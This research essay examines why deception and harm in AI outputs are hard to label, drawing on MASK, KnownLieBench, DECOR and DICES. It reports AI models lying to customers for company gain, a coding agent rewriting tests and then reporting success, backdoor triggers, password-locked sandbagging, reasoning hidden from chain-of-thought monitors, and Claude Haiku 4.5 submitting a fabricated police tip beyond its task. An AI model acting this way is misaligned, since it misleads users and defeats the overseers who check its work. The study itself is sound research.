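*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples of model behaviour that they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. The label is a claim about the model's beliefs and aims, so annotators who read only the transcript could all agree on it and still be wrong. A repair invoice could show whether a person selling a car knew it had been in a crash, but there would be no such document for a language model that wrote the same advert.

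If this view is right, neither Dawid and Skene's method nor soft labels can solve the problem, because both use only the readers' answers and add no information about the model.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, mainly want to test detectors, methods for warning that a model is deceiving someone. Testing a detector requires labels that mark deception. A developer who wants to reserve a place inside a model for representing deception needs the same labels earlier, to train the model.

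### What counts as lying or deceiving

No definition of lying is universally accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition is making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true.

A true statement can still be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied.

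People can also try to deceive without lying. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went out with Valentino last night. Novelists and actors produce false statements without lying, because they don't intend anyone to believe them. The addressee condition depends on what the speaker thinks is listening, so a person who knowingly talks to a waxwork cannot lie to it.

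Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues formally defined deception for AI systems in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using structural causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' decisions affect one another and the world. Roughly, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the deceiver does not believe. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false.

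This definition can be applied to a machine without examining its internal states. But it depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which a single transcript doesn't show.

### A reflex or a plan

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but does so by instinct. The only example of strategic deception is a poker player, who bluffs to influence what an opponent believes.

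It is hard to tell a learned habit from a plan to deceive. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. It may have thought about what its owner would believe, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is for the owner to look sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is probably repeating a habit.

The same question arises with language models. Researchers have trained one to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think this model is probably producing a trained response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. An annotator who sees it mislead Alice could still reasonably flag the transcript as deceptive.

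A less artificial example is a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides whether to lend. Its training data favours certain nationalities, but a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor does not detect. The summaries would read the same whether the model was planning to conceal its reasons or had only picked up a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues guess that it is a habit, because the training task was so narrow.

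A developer can investigate by running the model again with one detail changed. If a model wrote the car advert, for example, the developer could add a message in which the buyer mentions seeing the repair invoice. A model that is trying to influence what the buyer believes should change its story, while one with a habit of writing "never been in an accident" may repeat it.

### Playing a part

Most chatbots are trained to be honest, so researchers who need examples of deception often put a model in a fictional situation that encourages it to deceive. It is then unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a role, as it might if a user asked for a scene from a spy novel.

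Smith and colleagues examined prompts from MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025 to measure how honest models are under pressure. The benchmark elicits a model's belief and tests whether its answer in a pressured scenario contradicts that belief. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK's procedure would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation.

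They then showed several Google models the MASK prompts, along with prompts from real users for comparison, and asked whether each was likely to come up in real use. The larger, newer models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, was the exception. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess each prompt author's job, it often answered "AI safety researcher" or something similar for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

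This evidence is only suggestive, because asking whether a prompt is realistic may lead a model to consider a possibility that did not affect its original answer. Still, invented scenarios may be less useful for labelling with better models, which are better at recognising them.

A model may also say something false because it is trying to follow instructions. An early version of one dataset asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, required a single-letter reply, and said that the user would build a bioweapon if the answer was correct. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model faced a conflict between refusing and obeying the instruction to give one letter. They add that it may have intended to deceive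 but been unable to suppress its usual disclaimer.

### When a prompt changes what the model believes

Researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation, then label the model deceptive if it contradicts that belief in another. This works only if the belief is the same in both conversations.

In the instructions that precede a conversation, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then introduced itself as Qwen. Gemini normally identifies itself correctly, so an annotator could label this a lie. But when the researchers told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still called itself Qwen. When they made the same request after a MASK prompt, it almost always returned to its usual identity.

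They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was honest but mistaken. Gemini dropped the new identity easily if it had originally been told to "pretend" to be Qwen, or if the character was implausible, which counts against the alternative explanation that it was just following instructions very faithfully. It also gave up being Qwen after long questioning with convincing evidence. That fits a change of belief, but a very persistent performance might end the same way.

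We usually work out what others believe from what they want and what they do. If a dog keeps going back to a cupboard, we infer that it probably believes there is food inside, because we know that dogs want food. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its aims, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. The model also has few opportunities to act on a belief in ordinary conversation. If it asserts one thing today and the opposite tomorrow, we have no more reason to treat one statement as its belief than the other.

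Smith and colleagues hold that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the model's behaviour. They accept that several attributions may predict the behaviour equally well, and that no further fact may determine which is correct. Some transcripts may therefore have no correct label for strategic deception, even if someone could run every experiment.

### Telling a model to lie

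The easiest way to get labels is to tell the model to lie and label whatever it produces as a lie. Zou, Phan and colleagues used a version of this in *Representation Engineering* (2023), an influential early work on reading and controlling a model's representations. They gave the model the same statement twice, first telling it to pretend to be an honest person and then a dishonest one. They used the difference between the two representations to find a direction for honesty.

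Such contrast pairs need no annotators, and the statement's topic and wording cancel out because both halves share them. The instruction doesn't cancel out, so the resulting direction could represent dishonesty, acting, obeying an unusual request or having just read the word "dishonest". If a developer used these labels to train an anchor and later deleted that anchor, the model might lose its ability to play a villain but still be able to mislead a customer.

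### Marking known falsehoods

Another option is to ignore intent and count any statement the model believes to be false as a lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection for testing lie detectors, uses this definition. It varies both the subject of the belief (the model's own identity, for example) and the reason for lying. Some philosophers would accept this definition. *Lying and Deception* describes a recent argument that lying does not require an intention to deceive.

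Examples of known falsehoods are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues also point out that a model must be able to state known falsehoods to lie strategically, so a detector for them could be useful. But whether a statement is a known falsehood still depends on what the model believes. The model that misleads Alice may know its answer is wrong, or may have learned that her name changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a character's lines in a story count as known falsehoods.

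A label for falsehoods also misses anyone who deceives as Mary did. Even when every relevant fact is in the prompt, the label depends on which statement the annotator checks. In one MASK scenario, a church has rats, and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model answered that they did, but invented a pest control company and claimed that the rats stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the answer contradicts one chosen fact, in this case that the staff knew, so it labelled the answer honest. A second model, asked whether the whole transcript contained a lie, flagged it. When Smith and colleagues read the transcripts themselves, they often found such verdicts more convincing than MASK's labels.

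### Checking first what the model knew

A false statement can also come from ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark, KnownLieBench, that tries to rule this out. A model acts as a customer service agent and deals with, for example, a shopper who is owed a refund to their card. Before the conversation, the same model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The results include only cases in which it answers correctly.

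The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three sets of instructions. The first says that the company would rather keep the money but doesn't tell the model to lie. The second tells it to deny the refund and give a false explanation. The third gives it no reason to lie, to measure how often it makes false claims anyway. A judge model must quote the exact words of any false claim, and a program checks that the quotation appears in the transcript.

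There are 112 cases in eight areas of business, including 48 in which the company is right to refuse. These are some of the results for customers who start out with little trust in the agent:

| Model | Lied when it had only an incentive | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

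On average, the 18 models lied about a quarter of the time when given an incentive and 69% of the time when instructed to. The lies they told on their own initiative also less often involved an invented policy, an omission or pressure on the customer. Part of that difference may come from the instructions to lie, which included worked examples. Even so, a developer who labelled only instructed lies would have many examples from MiniMax-M2.7 of something it rarely does unprompted.

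The knowledge check makes ignorance an unlikely explanation when an agent denies a refund it has just identified as due. It doesn't cover everything counted as a lie in the results, because the agent may also invent a fee or deadline that wasn't in the neutral question. It also doesn't show that the agent believes the customer is real, and the agent is still playing a role.

One result resembles the test with the sceptical dog owner. Models lied about equally often whether the customer started with high, medium or low trust, although trusting customers caught far fewer of the lies. This is at most weak evidence that the models lied out of habit rather than as part of a plan aimed at the customer's beliefs, because they could judge the customer's trust only from the conversation and may often have told their first lie before the customer had revealed much.

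The same researchers also used 16 separate scenarios to measure how strongly the internal states of two models favoured "yes" over "no" as the answer to whether the customer was eligible. The signal was similar under honest and deceptive instructions when the customer asked, but lower under deceptive instructions when the model began to answer. In one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the signal already distinguished eligible from ineligible customers when the customer asked, so the information was available before the false answer. The researchers warn that the signal is not a direct measure of belief. Showing that it was one would require cases in which the model's belief was already known.

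### Reading the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes in its reasoning that the user must not find out about a crash, and its answer hides the crash, the label "deceptive" is hard to dispute. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, because the most sophisticated deception they know of still depends on written reasoning.

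This method labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write it down. Every positive example would then contain explicit talk of deceiving, and an anchor trained on those examples might represent the talk rather than the deception itself. If training also included a repulsion term, it would push silent deception away from the anchor. The developer could delete the anchor direction, see all the incriminating reasoning disappear, and still have a model that deceives as before.

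Silent deception may also become easier for future models. They may be able to do more reasoning without writing it out, encode their reasoning in innocent-looking text, or reason in numbers instead of words.

### Training models to deceive

A developer can also train a model to deceive, so that the developer knows in advance which answers are deceptive. But this training acts on what the model says and may teach it only a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is probably all that models learn when they are trained to hide an ability until the user enters a password.

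A more ambitious method first gives the model a belief. Researchers write many documents about an invented world in which some claim is true, train the model on them, and then train it to deny the claim. But they still have to check whether the model believes the claim. Smith and colleagues cite work that found this training does not always instill the belief, especially when the claim is implausible. Training the model to hide its belief more thoroughly also removes the usual evidence that it has one.

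One way around this is to choose beliefs that affect more than what the model says about them. For example, researchers have trained models to assume that the user is a man or a woman and never to reveal the assumption. The assumption still influences their advice, so the researchers can check for it without asking the models.

### Collecting natural cases

Models that act as agents provide better evidence of deception than models that only talk, because their actions can contradict their words. If a coding agent rewrites a test so that faulty code will pass, then reports that the code works, the record of its edits is some evidence that the report was deceptive.

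Real cases also have more possible explanations than cases researchers design. The agent may have learned that reports of success get high marks from an automatic grader, and write them without considering what the user will believe. Smith and colleagues think much of this behaviour is probably reflexive, and in 2025 they considered it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

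They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards bluffing, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that model starts to win more than half the games, the detector probably works. A developer could adapt this to a shaped model by deleting the deception direction and checking whether the model becomes worse at bluffing but no worse at games that don't involve bluffing. The developer would still need another source for the labels, because the game could only test them afterwards.

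### Experts who agree

But annotators can sometimes agree very well about deception. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) took 600 scenarios, 120 in each of five areas, from an existing benchmark in which a model is under pressure to mislead someone. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a "thought" and a response for each scenario. Two experts in deception by language models then labelled every thought and response separately. They followed a written theory that recognises three forms of deception: making things up, concealing important facts, and being vague to hide a problem.

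| Area | Kappa for thoughts | Kappa for responses |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.865 | 0.933 |
| Healthcare | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Social interactions | 0.964 | 0.877 |
| Entertainment | 0.882 | 0.868 |
| Education | 0.680 | 0.554 |
| All | 0.870 | 0.836 |

Cohen's kappa for the responses as a whole is much higher than the 0.50 that WildGuard's annotators reached for harmful responses, although they had a different task and different texts. Deception is therefore not always harder to label than harm. Two experts can label deception consistently when the prompt contains the relevant facts and they have a theory to follow.

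Education was the exception, accounting for 26 of the 49 responses on which the experts disagreed. Cai and colleagues explain that strategic vagueness was hard to tell from the simplification that teaching requires. A teacher who tells children that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets leaves things out on purpose, to help them understand. To distinguish this from concealment, an annotator has to judge the speaker's aim, and agreement was lowest where the theory's categories left most of that judgement to the annotator.

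DECOR itself is an automatic method that avoids the question of aims. A language model splits the facts in the prompt into single statements and gives each a weight w from 1 to 3 (decisive). It then scores from 0 to 1 how far the response omits each fact, falsifies it, changes the subject to avoid it, or obscures it. If m is the average of those four scores, the index for the whole response is

deception index = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i

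In one scenario, a marketing manager wants a fake original price that will make a discount on headphones look large. The five facts have weights of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2, totalling 11. The true market price of $80 has a weight of 3. Suppose a response manipulates only that fact, with an average score of 0.75. The response's index is 3 × 0.75 / 11 = 0.20. Manipulating only the manager's job title, which has a weight of 1, to the same degree would give an index of 0.07.

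When GPT-4o did the scoring, a randomly chosen deceptive response ranked above a randomly chosen honest one 93.5% of the time, compared with 89.9% when GPT-4o simply judged whether each response was deceptive. Both figures assume the experts' consensus labels are correct.

### Why agreement is not validity

Kappa measures only whether different annotators would assign the same labels (reliability), not whether the labels measure what they are supposed to (validity).

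In one *DECOR* scenario, the prompt casts the model as a celebrity's publicist who has agreed to help invent an illness, and asks for a believable tweet about it. In its thought, the model works out what would make the excuse convincing, and its response is a tweet about exhaustion and dehydration. The annotators labelled both the thought and the response as deceptive, and few readers would object, since the tweet would mislead fans.

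But the model did what the user asked and did not mislead the user, and the fans did not exist. It may have treated the request as a writing exercise. The thought it wrote doesn't show whether it did, because the prompt required one. The annotators' verdict is sound as a label for deceptive text, but it could easily be wrong as a label for strategic deception by the model, and agreement from a third expert would not make that second label more likely to be right.

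Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a plainly misleading statement. The model is role-playing in 50 of those, responding to a trigger in 40, and deceiving strategically in 10. Two annotators who flag exactly those 100 agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. But if the developer wants to find strategic deception, 90 of the 100 flags are wrong. An anchor trained on them would get nine tenths of its training signal from role-play and triggered responses. A detector could miss every case of strategic deception and still appear to perform well, because it could catch the other 90 flagged transcripts.

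The numbers are invented, and no one knows the real proportions. The labels might also work better than this example suggests, if a model uses the same internal mechanism for acting out a lie as for actually lying. Smith and colleagues don't rule that out, but they argue that nobody can check it without some trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

### When a label for behaviour is enough

For many purposes, a developer doesn't need to know what the model intended. A customer who loses a refund because of the agent's false explanation is harmed whether or not the agent meant to deceive. The company can write a rule against telling customers they are not owed something when the record shows that they are, and annotators who have the record can apply it. Similarly, a developer who doesn't want a model to write fake medical excuses for publicists can use the labels from *DECOR* without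 changing them.

Smith and colleagues accept much of this. They give flattery as an example of misleading behaviour that developers can measure from the outside and reduce by ordinary training. They focus on strategic deception because a model that knew about the measurements might behave well only while being measured. Its answers during testing would look like an honest model's, so labelling them by behaviour would classify them as honest.

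Representation shaping falls between these cases. People wrote much of the text that a developer might label, such as adverts and job references, so labels on it describe human deception. With good labels, the anchor may come to represent deception as a subject that the model reads about. It is unclear whether the model would use that representation when it deceives someone itself. Shaping is meant to keep a concept in one place, but the labels bring together only the cases that the developer has marked and others like them. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms by default. A developer who wants to remove the model's own deception would therefore also need labelled examples of it, which raises the earlier questions about reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs.

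### A false tip to the police

A real case shows how far those questions can be answered. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an incident on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated exercise in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form and submitted it.

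According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote in its tip that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) treats this as an invented eyewitness account, and almost all annotators would probably call the message deceptive.

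The tip reads like a generic example of what people write in such a form. It mentions "the description", but the page contained no description of the killer. Someone who wanted detectives to believe in a sighting would probably have avoided that mistake, though a careless liar might not have. Anthropic could test whether the tip was a reflex or a plan by repeating the exercise with pages that differ in what the police already know. If the model were trying to convince the police, its story should change to fit what they know.

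The model had to produce example tasks, so it may have written as an imaginary member of the public, without having a real detective in mind. If it believed that nobody would read the form, it did not lie by the traditional definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognises tests. Anthropic's system card, which Willison (2025) quotes, reports many clear signs of this in three families of scenarios, about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. But those scenarios were invented and far-fetched, while the police page was real, so the model may not have reacted to it the same way.

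Anthropic has investigated this kind of question before, after other incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, then had the model continue from there. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A similar edit to the Philadelphia transcript could state that detectives read every tip. If the model then left the form alone, that would suggest it had not expected a real reader the first time.

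The least likely explanation seems to be that the prompt had changed Haiku's beliefs. Gemini called itself Qwen because its instructions identified it as Qwen, but the published account of Haiku's instructions includes nothing about Haiku having been in Philadelphia or seen anyone there. Haiku therefore had no basis for believing what it wrote, unless it had adopted a local resident's point of view, which would again be role-play.

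The most defensible label is therefore "false statement, intent unknown". That was enough for Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which classifies the case by what the model did, submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A developer who wanted to use the same transcript to determine where a model represents strategic deception would have to run the experiments first.

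## Whether disagreement over harm comes from mistakes, unclear rules or values

People who label harm disagree even about very short texts, although they don't usually have to guess at hidden intentions. In one test conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), 61 of 104 annotators called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and eight were unsure.

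### Why the cause matters

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement over harm. An annotator may have made a mistake, such as judging the user's remark instead of the chatbot's reply. The rules may be unclear, perhaps because they don't cover a chatbot that plays along with a racist suggestion without adding to it. Or two annotators may read the rules the same way but have different values, so that one considers the reply more harmful than the other does.

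The remedy for mistakes is better training and quality control, and the remedy for unclear rules is a better labelling policy. In both cases it makes sense to look for one right label, whether by Dawid and Skene's method or by prescriptive labelling. If annotators have different values, the developer has to decide whom to represent, and correcting the "errors" would delete somebody's considered opinion. A developer could also mistake a misreading for a difference in values and, in jury learning, count it as a juror's opinion.

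The cause of disagreement also affects what a shaped model learns, because a shared misreading produces systematic errors in the labels. If many annotators flag conversations because of what the user wrote, an anchor meant for harmful replies will also attract harmful requests. Deleting that anchor could then make the model worse at recognising requests it should refuse.

### A dataset with 123 annotators per conversation

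The lynching conversation comes from DICES-350, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DICES Dataset*. It contains 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 annotators lived in the US and reported their gender, age group and ethnicity. Each judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation, which makes 43,050 annotations. Most annotation projects use only three to five people per conversation, too few to compare groups.

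Each annotator answered 16 questions about possible problems, including harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the overall label unsafe, so occasional mistakes on individual questions add up. If someone wrongly answers "yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently, they will flag 15% of harmless conversations.

Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 annotators from their analysis for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 still disagreed a great deal. Just over 60% of their labels were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

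A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts checked the label. The expert's label differed from the majority label of the other annotators on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. The majority may have misapplied the rules in these cases, since the experts also write the guidelines for annotators, or the experts may equally have stricter standards than the public. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs from error, badly designed tasks and poor-quality items.

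### How much demographic groups explain

If values cause the disagreement, and people with similar backgrounds tend to share values, demographic groups should differ in what they flag. Homan and colleagues tested this with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of individual annotators, conversations and groups together. In simplified form:

score = annotator's strictness + conversation's severity + effects of the annotator's groups

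A higher score makes "unsafe" more likely. The analysis combines DICES-350 with a sister dataset of 990 conversations, with 252 annotators in total across the US and India. The odds ratios below compare each group's odds of giving a more severe label with those of the bracketed group, holding the other listed characteristics fixed.

| Group | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian (White) | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
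| Indigenous (White) | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Latine (White) | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 |
| Black (White) | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| East Asian (White) | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Women (men) | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| High school or less (college) | 1.31 | 0.95 to 1.78 |
| Older (trend across three age groups) | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

The figures are better read as a ranking than as exact sizes, because Homan and colleagues describe a probit model, whose coefficients don't convert exactly into odds ratios. The largest effect, for South Asian annotators, may partly reflect living in India, because the model has no term for country.

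Some effects depend on combinations of characteristics. Women flagged less often than men among East Asian annotators, but more often than men among White and South Asian annotators. Estimates for other combinations are based on very few people. For example, only ten annotators were Indigenous, and the extra effect of having no education beyond high school in that group has an odds ratio of 3.1, with an interval from 0.8 to 15.7.

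Most of the variation between individual annotators remains after accounting for their demographic groups. An annotator one standard deviation stricter than average had 2.33 times the average annotator's odds of giving a more severe label in a model without demographic information, and 2.25 times in the most detailed model. By another measure, the demographic effects and the stage of data collection accounted for 28% of the variation, but adding them raised the share explained by the whole model only from 59% to 60%.

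In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) also found that annotators' backgrounds explained little. They asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Annotators' traits, including demographics and psychological measures of values and empathy, explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. A short general questionnaire may also miss the values that matter for a given prompt, such as how someone weighs helping a curious reader against helping a dangerous one.

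A small average difference between groups can hide a large one on particular texts. Black annotators' overall odds of flagging a conversation were only 1.14 times those of White annotators, but 70% of Black annotators flagged the lynching conversation, compared with 36% of White annotators. Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, and each group had only about 25 people. Still, the gap suggests that it is useful to examine which kinds of text divide people, as well as how strict each group is overall.

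### Learning each annotator's rules

Oesterling and colleagues try to do this with what they call Annotator Policy Models. They could have asked annotators to explain their labels, but that takes time, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. Their method uses only the labels that annotators have already given. It has four steps:

1. **Build a list of concepts.** GPT-4o reads texts from a safety dataset and lists words and phrases relevant to safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". Their main list has 483 concepts.
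2. **Mark which concepts occur in each text.** A program measures how similar the text is to each concept and keeps the closest matches, about ten per text. The marks are meant to be factual, recording that a text mentions weapons but not whether the mention is harmful.
3. **Fit a simple rule model to each annotator's labels.** The model predicts "safe" unless the concepts in the text provide evidence of harm.
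4. **Compare the rules.** Because all the models use the same concepts, the researchers can list the rules that one annotator's model has and another's lacks.

They use two kinds of rule model. One gives each concept i a weight w_i and calculates

P(unsafe) = σ(b + Σ w_i c_i), with every w_i ≥ 0

where c_i is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and b sets the starting point. When GPT-4o was the annotator, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33 and "violence" only 0.26. The other kind joins concepts with "and" and "or". Part of GPT-4o's model flagged a text if it involved weaponry, or explosives, or both substances and ways of taking drugs.

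In both kinds, a concept can only make a text more likely to count as unsafe. This excludes silly rules such as "safe if it mentions food", but it also makes some sensible exceptions awkward to express. For example, if an annotator accepts drug doses in medical advice, a medical setting makes the text safer under their rule.

### Testing the rule models

In the first tests, five judge models from the GPT and Qwen families labelled replies about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of judges disagreed on 10–20% of the items. One disputed reply explained that water or floor wax makes a floor slippery.

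These judges had to choose between the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with no definition of either in their instructions, so unclear rules could account for much of the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that human annotators would probably disagree even more.

On BeaverTails items not used to fit the rule models, the weighted version predicted the judges' labels with 73–82% accuracy, while the and/or version's accuracy was 71–83%. Accuracy was similar on WildGuard's data, at 74–80%, even though the concepts came from BeaverTails. But the and/or rules caught only 48–62% of the WildGuard texts that a judge had flagged, so much of what these judges considered unsafe doesn't appear in their rules.

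A second test used two artificial annotators, both GPT-4o with an extra instruction. "Alice" had to treat weapons as safe, and "Bob" had to treat drugs as safe. Comparing their rule models recovered this difference, since the concepts that only Alice's model used all concerned drugs and those that only Bob's used all concerned weapons. The test was fairly easy because the concept list already had many entries about both subjects. A difference over sarcasm or condescension might not match any concept on the list.

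The third test checked whether changing the concepts in a text would change the annotator's label. GPT-4o received an unsafe text and the annotator's rule model, and made small edits meant to change the rule model's prediction to "safe". The judge then labelled the edited text. The edits changed a large proportion of the judges' labels to "safe", and the rule model's predictions matched the judges' labels on most of the edited texts.

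That is better evidence than prediction alone, but the edits often changed several things at once. In one case, GPT-4o turned advice about posting a bomb into advice about posting a gift and replaced the chemicals with wrapping paper. Almost any account of why the original was unsafe would predict the new label. In other cases, it left the dangerous content unchanged and added a note calling it fictional.

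### What the rules revealed in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then fitted a rule model to the labels of each of the 123 human annotators in DICES-350, and another to the experts' labels. They wrote a new concept list that included user and chatbot behaviours, such as "asks a follow-up question". The rules that appeared in an annotator's model but not in the experts' model fell into three patterns.

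Some annotators flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful and the chatbot answered safely. They seem to have judged the whole conversation instead of the last reply, which Oesterling and colleagues classify as a mistake. This analysis includes all 123 annotators, so some of these mistakes may come from the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded.

Other annotators flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The experts labelled these replies safe, but an annotator might reasonably think that ignoring a hateful remark amounts to accepting it. A third group of rules concerned follow-up questions, which can keep a conversation about a harmful topic going. Oesterling and colleagues attribute both disputes to an unclear policy, which didn't specify how to treat such replies.

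To look for differences in values, they fitted rule models to the majority label within each demographic group. Millennials had a rule that Generation X and older annotators lacked. It covered conversations with false claims in which the chatbot was kind and changed the subject. In one such conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

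Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority had labelled safe. Training a model on the majority's labels would not teach it those rules. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding them to the majority's rules, so that a text counts as unsafe if it matches any group's rule. Because rules can only flag texts as unsafe, this would let each group make the policy stricter but not relax it.

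### Why the rules don't identify the cause

The same labels can have different causes. GPT-4o treated weapons as safe in the Alice test because it was instructed to. A person could produce the same labels after misreading the policy, or because they see nothing wrong with giving advice about weapons. In either case, the person would get the same rule model. Oesterling and colleagues accept that their method shows what annotators disagree about "but not why".

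An annotator who flags a conversation because of the user's hateful remark may have understood that the task is to judge the reply, and may believe that a friendly reply to such a remark is harmful. A researcher could test this by replacing the friendly reply with a firm refusal and checking whether the annotator still flags the conversation.

Unclear rules are also hard to separate from values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats unclear guidelines, like slips, as noise to remove. This works well when hardly anyone will mind which answer the developer picks, as in an example from *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) where annotators don't know whether pictures of birds count as birds. But a developer who decides whether a chatbot may ignore a hateful remark is taking a side in a disagreement over values. Oesterling and colleagues recognise that clarifying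 a policy often requires this kind of choice.

The concepts also have problems. Oesterling and colleagues publish models of two judges, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, for WildGuard's data. In both, "offensive content" has the greatest weight. This is hardly a factual description, and annotators may disagree about what is offensive. For DICES, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, decided which concepts were present, and any mistakes could affect the rules. One rule that distinguished college-educated annotators required both coordinated misinformation and a chatbot that refused to answer. It picked out one conversation, in which the chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough. The rule separates the two groups' labels on that conversation, but it's hard to believe that it describes anyone's reason for choosing a label.

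The comparison with the experts covers only rules that annotators have and the experts lack. Such rules can explain why an annotator flagged something the experts considered safe. But when the majority differed from the experts, the majority had usually *not* flagged something that the experts had. Misreading the task in the way described would not explain those cases.

Group differences can also arise by chance. If 45% of all annotators would flag a conversation, the overall majority label is "safe", but a random group of 25 people would still have a majority for "unsafe" 31% of the time. A rule model fitted to that group's labels could then produce a rule that matches them. Forming groups at random and counting their unique rules would show how much of the pattern to expect by chance. Even real group differences wouldn't show that group membership causes anyone's values, and Oesterling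 and colleagues don't claim that they do.

### Asking the same people again

Asking annotators to label the same texts twice can help separate differences in values from other causes of disagreement. If an annotator flags a text on Monday and accepts it on Thursday, a stable difference in values can't explain the change. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring annotators' agreement with themselves as well as with one another.

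Suppose each person has a fixed view of every text but sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident. Let s be the rate at which people contradict themselves when someone asks them again, and d the share of texts on which two people have different views. If both people slip equally often, they will disagree at a rate of

d(1 − s) + (1 − d)s

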